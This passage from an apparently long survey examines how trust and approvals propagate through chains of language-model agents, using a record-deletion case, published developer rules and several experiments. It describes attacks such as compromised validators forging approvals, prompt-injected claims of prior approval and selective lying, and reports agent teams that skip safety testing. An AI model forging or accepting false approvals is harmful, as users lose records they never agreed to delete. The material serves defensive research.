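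A confirmation step helps only if it reaches a person. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, describes three mechanisms that teams call human approval. The first is a message card that no process is waiting for, and the second is a yes-or-no field that the calling service fills in as part of the request. In the third, the run stops before the agent can use the tool and resumes only when an identified person decides. Bertram counts only the third as an approval gate. The yes-or-no field is still a relayed approval, because the dispatcher can set it to "yes" as easily as it can write that the user agreed.

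The user can also sign the approval, so that the relays carry the original instead of describing it. The worker can check the signature as Alice could check Bob's, so the number of relays doesn't affect p. The remaining risk is that the key isn't the user's or that somebody else has used it. If the worker puts that risk at 1%, p is 0.99, which is above the threshold of 0.952.

The signed text has to be specific, because the dispatcher could attach a signed "yes, go ahead" to any request. The user should name the records and the action, set an expiry time, and include a one-time number so that nobody can use the approval twice. Even then, a relay could hold back a later message in which the user changes their mind. When a wrong action would cause a large loss, the worker should also check that the approval still stands.

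Neither remedy gives a user rights they lack. A temporary employee's signature on the order proves that the employee gave it, but the worker should still refuse it.

### Attackers who choose when to lie

All these probabilities rest on the assumption that a relay's errors are random. A relay's 0.95 comes mostly from messages that nobody had a reason to falsify. Attackers who control the dispatcher can pass on routine messages faithfully and lie only when they would gain from it, as Mallory did after her 99 honest signatures. Attackers who don't control the dispatcher may still be able to make it report an approval that never happened by planting instructions in a document it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

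A dispatcher might relay 1,000 messages, of which 990 are routine and accurate and ten are false approvals for deletions with L = 20. Since 99% of its messages are accurate, p appears to be 0.99 if the other relays never err, and the worker goes ahead each time. At that value of p, the expected total gain from ten deletions is 10 × (0.99 − 0.01 × 20) = 7.9, but these ten produce a loss of 200.

The worker could keep a separate record for high-stakes messages. This would expose a relay that garbles complicated approvals by mistake, but it is weak protection against an attacker, because such messages are rare and the attacker may need only one successful lie. An attacker can also try the same lie on many workers until one accepts it.

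This objection rules out using average reliability alone to authorise a potentially damaging action. The averages are still useful because agents also make honest mistakes, like turning "archive" into "delete". But where somebody could profit from a false approval, the worker should rely on evidence the relays can't forge, or limit the damage a lie can do. For example, it could move the records to a holding area for thirty days instead of erasing them. If that lowers L from 20 to 2, the total loss from the ten false approvals falls from 200 to 20. Limiting how many records the worker may remove before it needs fresh confirmation would reduce the damage further.

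### Developers' written rules

AI companies publish rules for how models should treat instructions from different sources. These rules describe intended behaviour, so experiments are needed to test whether models follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026 edition) assigns authority by role. It distinguishes three kinds of principal whose instructions Anthropic's model, Claude, should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. A party's role depends on its place in the conversation, so an AI agent can be an operator or a user. When one instance of Claude directs others as subagents, it acts as their operator or user. Anything the subagents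 send back counts as information, so the orchestrating instance doesn't have to obey instructions in it.

The status of a message therefore depends on its direction. If the worker tells the dispatcher that the user has approved a deletion, the message is a report for the dispatcher to weigh, and discounting applies, but if the dispatcher tells the worker to delete the records, the message is an instruction from a principal.

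If a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the operator or to Anthropic, Askell and colleagues also think Claude should be wary of giving that text more than a user's level of trust. Operators can't grant users more than operator-level trust. These limits work like the cap on levels in PGP trust signatures, so a dispatcher in the user's role gets no extra trust by adding that the operator has approved the deletion too.

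The cap gives much less protection against a false claim of user approval. Once the dispatcher fills the user's role for the worker, it doesn't need to cite the human user, because its own instruction already has a user's authority. If the orchestrator and the planner each fill that role for the agent below them, authority reaches the bottom of the chain undiminished, much as it does under "speaks for", and a compromised dispatcher could use all of it.

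The remaining protection comes from rules about harm. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm of their instructions rises. They also list severe or irreversible harm among the things Claude shouldn't cause during a task, even if somebody asks for it. Like the threshold L/(L + G), both rules are stricter when the potential harm is greater, though they don't use numbers. The same is true of their advice to be more careful with instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than with instructions to be more cautious. If a false "don't delete" causes only a short delay, say L = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09, and even a poor relay's word is enough. That reasoning fails when a delay has serious consequences, for instance when the law requires the company to erase the records by a certain date.

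OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority based on its source, and higher levels override lower ones. Under the current arrangement, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Fifty independent reports of the same fact can make the worker nearly certain of it. Authority doesn't accumulate this way, so users who want something a developer has validly forbidden don't outrank the developer, however many of them there are.

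In the February 2025 edition, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless somebody with authority has told it to follow them. This is the published rule closest to the case of the dispatcher quoting the user. Its effect depends on how the developer has connected the agents. An approval that reaches the worker as tool output is only information, but the same words have a user's authority if the developer's software puts them in the user's turn.

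OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the previous edition and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new edition adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. If the orchestrator may not delete records, it may not have the worker delete them either. This rule caps authority at the sending end, whereas Anthropic's rule on unverified claims caps it at the receiving end. The worker can't tell whether an orchestrator has respected the restriction, so a cap on senders protects the records only if the agents above the worker follow it.

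Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction from the user can override it. He regrets the move, but reports an assessment by Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Under the new arrangement, a worker that mistakes the dispatcher's words for the user's could accept a waiver of this principle that the user never gave, as well as a false approval.

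## Experiments on trust between language-model agents

The worker in the deletion case must decide how to treat an approval that another agent reports. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built and attacked a system with the same weak point. A supervisor, an ordinary program, sends each task to a researcher agent and then to a validator agent, which approves or rejects it. An executor carries out approved tasks on a database of email records. The team used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each main test with three random seeds.

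In one attack, a compromised routine replaces the validator and issues forged approvals. In the other, the researcher retrieves a document containing a false claim that somebody has already approved the task. Safin and colleagues compared an executor that accepts any approval with one that itself checks for a signed, single-use token for that specific task and consults a policy to see whether the action is allowed.

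| Attack | Executor | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | Accepts any approval | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Checks token and policy | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Accepts any approval | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | Checks token and policy | 0% | 49.1% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about language models. The validator stayed compromised throughout because a routine that never called a model stood in for it. The 0% also follows largely from the design, since the main policy used the same labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. They repeated the test with a handwritten policy based only on the proposed action and the data it would affect, and it also blocked every unsafe task. But the same team wrote the policy and the tasks, so the result doesn't show how hard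 it would be to write a good policy for a real company.

A separate test, run with only one seed, tried each check on its own against an attacker who held the signing key. The signature alone gave no protection, because an attacker with the key can sign anything. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, but it would also let through a permitted action that nobody had requested, because it checks whether an action is permitted and not where the request came from.

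The second attack failed because the validator treated the false approvals as suspicious and rejected every unsafe task, along with about half of the safe ones. Safin and colleagues then added a filter, a further call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the validator reads them. The share of safe tasks wrongly blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, which the executor's checks then stopped. The validator had therefore blocked every unsafe task earlier by rejecting too much, rather than by telling safe tasks from unsafe ones. The false approvals were also blatant, as the researchers acknowledge, and subtler ones might get past both the filter and the validator. All the results come from one model and one arrangement of agents.

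### Judging messages by a model's attention

Safin and colleagues' filter looks for one kind of claim, whereas *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect messages that are false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. It uses a model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. Each fault tends to produce its own pattern across the model's attention heads, the components that assign the weights.

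For each message, the system averages every head's attention over the model's layers. Six simple classifiers, trained on messages that each had one known fault, turn these averages into a probability for each fault. The system discards a message if any probability is above its threshold. When the factual score is uncertain, a second model checks the claim with a web search.

He and colleagues tested the attention method on small groups of agents running Llama-3.1-8B, a small, now dated model. They arranged the agents in a chain, in a tree, or with every agent connected to every other, and used four kinds of attack. The method detected between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. Two simpler methods, one based on how improbable the text was and one that asked GPT-4o for ratings, detected between 43% and 68%. The attention method also flagged about 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack.

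The filter's benefit varied with the attack. When an attacker altered messages between fully connected agents answering physics questions, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. Another attack, which made an agent introduce subtle errors, raised the error rate of a chain of agents on the same questions from 41.7% to 69.3%. The filter lowered it to 51.4%, compared with 43.8% with the filter on and no attack. He and colleagues put the loss in accuracy at under 2%, but their own results show losses of up to 4.1 percentage points.

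The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But an agent that lies in one message out of twenty would stay far below 80%. A false report that the user approved a deletion can be relevant, consistent, clear and well written, and no web search will reveal what the user said.

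### Trust as a setting

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied how much one agent trusted another. The first agent holds sensitive information, and the second asks for help with a task that needs only part of it. For example, a project manager preparing a budget needs the team's total pay but not each person's salary. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A higher setting made the first agent less strict about requests and more willing to share details. The prompts also expressed trust in words. One told a company manager either not to trust a client at all or to trust him very much.

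The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final answer contains anything beyond what the task needs. Authorisation drift is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels, so it is zero if trust makes no difference. The study covered 1,488 conversations in 19 invented scenarios, using four models and three frameworks (the software that manages the exchange between agents).

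| Model and framework | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Authorisation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.0068 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.261 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.0093 (published as 0.0296) |

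The published drift for LangGraph doesn't fit the definition of drift as a variance, because rates between 0.261 and 0.468 can't have a variance above 0.0107. Xu and colleagues rank LangGraph as the framework most sensitive to trust, but with the corrected figure it falls well below AgentScope. AutoGen was the least sensitive, yet with DeepSeek it leaked the most at every level.

Some of the increase in leaks with trust follows from the set-up, since a higher trust setting loosened the checks and encouraged longer answers. The differences between models are more informative, because all four had the same settings. Llama-3-8B leaked as rarely as GPT at low trust but much more often than GPT at high trust. The increase also holds only on average. In one scenario with AutoGen, the leak rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4 as trust rose.

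Xu and colleagues report that trust also helps agents complete their tasks, which is why they call their result a paradox. However, the success figures they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, so they aren't separate evidence of a benefit.

Two defences reduced the leaks at high trust. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents cut Llama-3-8B's leak rate at a trust level of 0.9 from 0.71 to 0.38, and adding a guardian agent to supervise disclosures cut it to 0.36. Both defences raised the rate slightly at a trust level of 0.1. The experiments support Christianson's view of trust as exposure to risk, but they can't test transitivity, because no agent had to rely on what another agent said about a third.

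### Permissions that depend on the weakest layer

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, respond to the paradox by making an agent's permissions depend on five layers of trust: accuracy, cooperative behaviour, adherence to a role, social accountability and institutional governance. A controller estimates trust in each layer from counts of passed and failed checks, much like an opinion in subjective logic, except that older evidence counts for less and failures count for more than passes. If each failure counts three times, the estimate for an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75.

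The controller combines the layers with a generalised mean, which raises each value to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is negative, low values dominate, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the weakest layer's value. Nipu and colleagues used p = −6. With equal weights, four layers at 0.9 and one at 0.3 then give about 0.39, whereas the ordinary average is 0.78. Another rule lowers the value of any layer that depends on a failing one. The agent keeps a permission only while the combined value and the values of any layers required for that permission stay above set thresholds.

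This weakest-link limit applies across the layers of a single agent, so an agreeable manner cannot make up for inaccurate claims. It does not determine how far Alice should rely on Carol when Alice has only Bob's word, because it does not apply across the hops of a chain.

Nipu and colleagues tested the controller in a numerical simulation without any language models. A simulated agent passed about 90% of its checks in every layer for 80 steps. Its accuracy then fell to 30% while its behaviour remained agreeable, and the controller withdrew its permission after 3.1 steps on average. With these settings, the accuracy estimate alone would take roughly ten steps to fall to the threshold of 0.55. The combined value was therefore probably close to the threshold before the accuracy fell. If so, an honest agent could lose its permission after failing a few checks by chance. The bounds on the combined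 value held in all 20,000 random trials, which was guaranteed because Nipu and colleagues had proved them.

The simulation also supplied an informative check for every layer at every step. Checking whether a relayed approval is accurate would mean finding out what the user really said, which is the problem the worker started with.

### The classic models and decay per hop

Hardly any published experiments test EigenTrust, subjective logic or a fixed loss of trust per hop on language-model agents that pass messages to one another. EigenBench ranks models and *PaTAS* deals with neural networks, but neither involves a chain of agents relaying a claim.

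More work exists on direct trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified their most reliable peer from past exchanges more than 90% of the time on an easier set of questions. On a harder set, small models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gives negotiating agents a reputation system based on the beta distribution, but each agent uses only its own evidence. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) does let agents share second-hand reputations, through gossip about others they haven't met. *TrustFlow* (2026) proposes an algorithm that passes reputation between agents topic by topic.

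Language models can also reason about transitivity when asked. *LLM4Trust* gave eight models questions about diagrams of who trusts whom, including some on conditional transitivity, and the best combinations of model and prompt answered over 97% of them correctly. That doesn't show whether a model applies the same reasoning when another agent tells it that the user has agreed.

Estimates of loss per hop are mostly calculated, not measured. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each hop loses 3% of the user's intent and calculates that a chain of five agents loses about 14.1%. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) tests agents that delegate hop by hop, but it measures how often attacks succeed and whether an auditor can identify the malicious agent, not how trust changes along the chain.

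Decay, which protects the user when it applies to trust, can make a system less cautious when it applies to suspicion. *MemLineage* (2026) labels outside content as untrusted and extends the label to whatever an agent derives from it. In some versions, the label's weight falls at each step, and the system treats the content as trusted once the weight is below a threshold. For example, with a starting weight of 1, a decay factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the weight at the fifth step is 0.41, so the system no longer treats the content as untrusted.

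In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) came closest to measuring decay among agents. For each of 32 real cases from 2025, three agents judged in turn, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote. All three read the same official evidence, and each passed its verdict and reasons to the next. The first also read ten social-media comments, mostly in favour of recall.

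The comments moved the first agent's verdict towards recall by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. The first handover kept 61% of the shift and the second kept 74% of what remained, so a single rate of decay doesn't fit. Most of the influence came from the reasons given with the verdicts. On a slightly different measure, the second and third agents shifted by an average of 0.097 when they received verdicts with reasons, but only 0.021 without them. The formal models of chains leave out such reasons and pass on only the number.

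Hsu and colleagues attribute the decline to each receiver's own evidence. When the verdict it received conflicted with that evidence, a receiver tended to move part of the way back. The wider the gap between the two, the smaller the fraction of it that receivers corrected, whereas the pull towards the base rate in subjective logic is a fixed fraction. Receivers moved back by 0.128, or about 38% of the gap, when the gap was one step on the seven-point scale, and by 0.222, or at most 22%, when it was three steps or more.

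Unlike these agents, a worker that receives a relayed approval has no evidence of its own about what the user said. If influence fades mainly because receivers check what they are told against other evidence, a false approval could pass through three agents without losing any influence.

### Agents that share their errors

The figure of 0.857 for three relays is based on the assumption that their errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes the same assumption about repeated calls to one model, on the grounds that each call uses a different random seed. A new seed can change the model's answer, but it doesn't correct errors the model has learned. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) instead assumes that agents with the same base model and prompt often make the same systematic errors.

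Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

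Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their errors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that agents built on different models still tend to share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

Suppose three reviewing agents each miss a false approval 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. *Phase Transition* represents dependence by letting the agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ and independently otherwise. With ρ = 0.5, all three miss the false approval (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.001) = 5.05% of the time, about fifty times as often as with independent errors. Adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of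 AI agents* (2026) likewise concludes that dependence leaves some error in a committee's votes, however large the committee is.

Shared errors make a chain of relays more reliable, because every agent has to get the message right. If three relays each have a reliability of 0.95, the probability that all three are faithful rises from 0.857 with independent errors to about 0.904 with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5. This helps little if somebody is attacking the chain, because a message that deceives one agent will probably deceive others built on the same model.

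Agents also lose independence by reading one another's work. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which of them had caused a failure. When they voted separately, 0% to 39% of votes were unanimous, depending on the model and the test. After reading one another's reports, 30% to 79% were. Hsu and colleagues found that an agent repeated the previous agent's verdict 76% of the time if both ran on the same model and 53% if they didn't. Fusing such reports as if they were independent would double-count the evidence they share.

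### Agents that check less in a team

Discounting also assumes that Bob is as reliable inside a chain as he is alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In another, they wrote one to recommend news articles. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal that no program could fully meet together, so the agents had to balance the two.

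The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below a single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of septic patients whom the program treats. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

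Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer couldn't have predicted either gap from tests of single agents.

On the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. For news they accounted for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The language model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each program's final score, though it had to support every label with a quotation.

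A loss of vigilance like this could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one agent working alone misses 10% of false approvals, but two agents that rely on each other miss 40% each. Even if their errors are independent, 16% of false approvals get past both, so the pair does worse than the single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. Reviews by dedicated reviewers, the other programmers or the manager didn't reliably work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a single agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any part of it.
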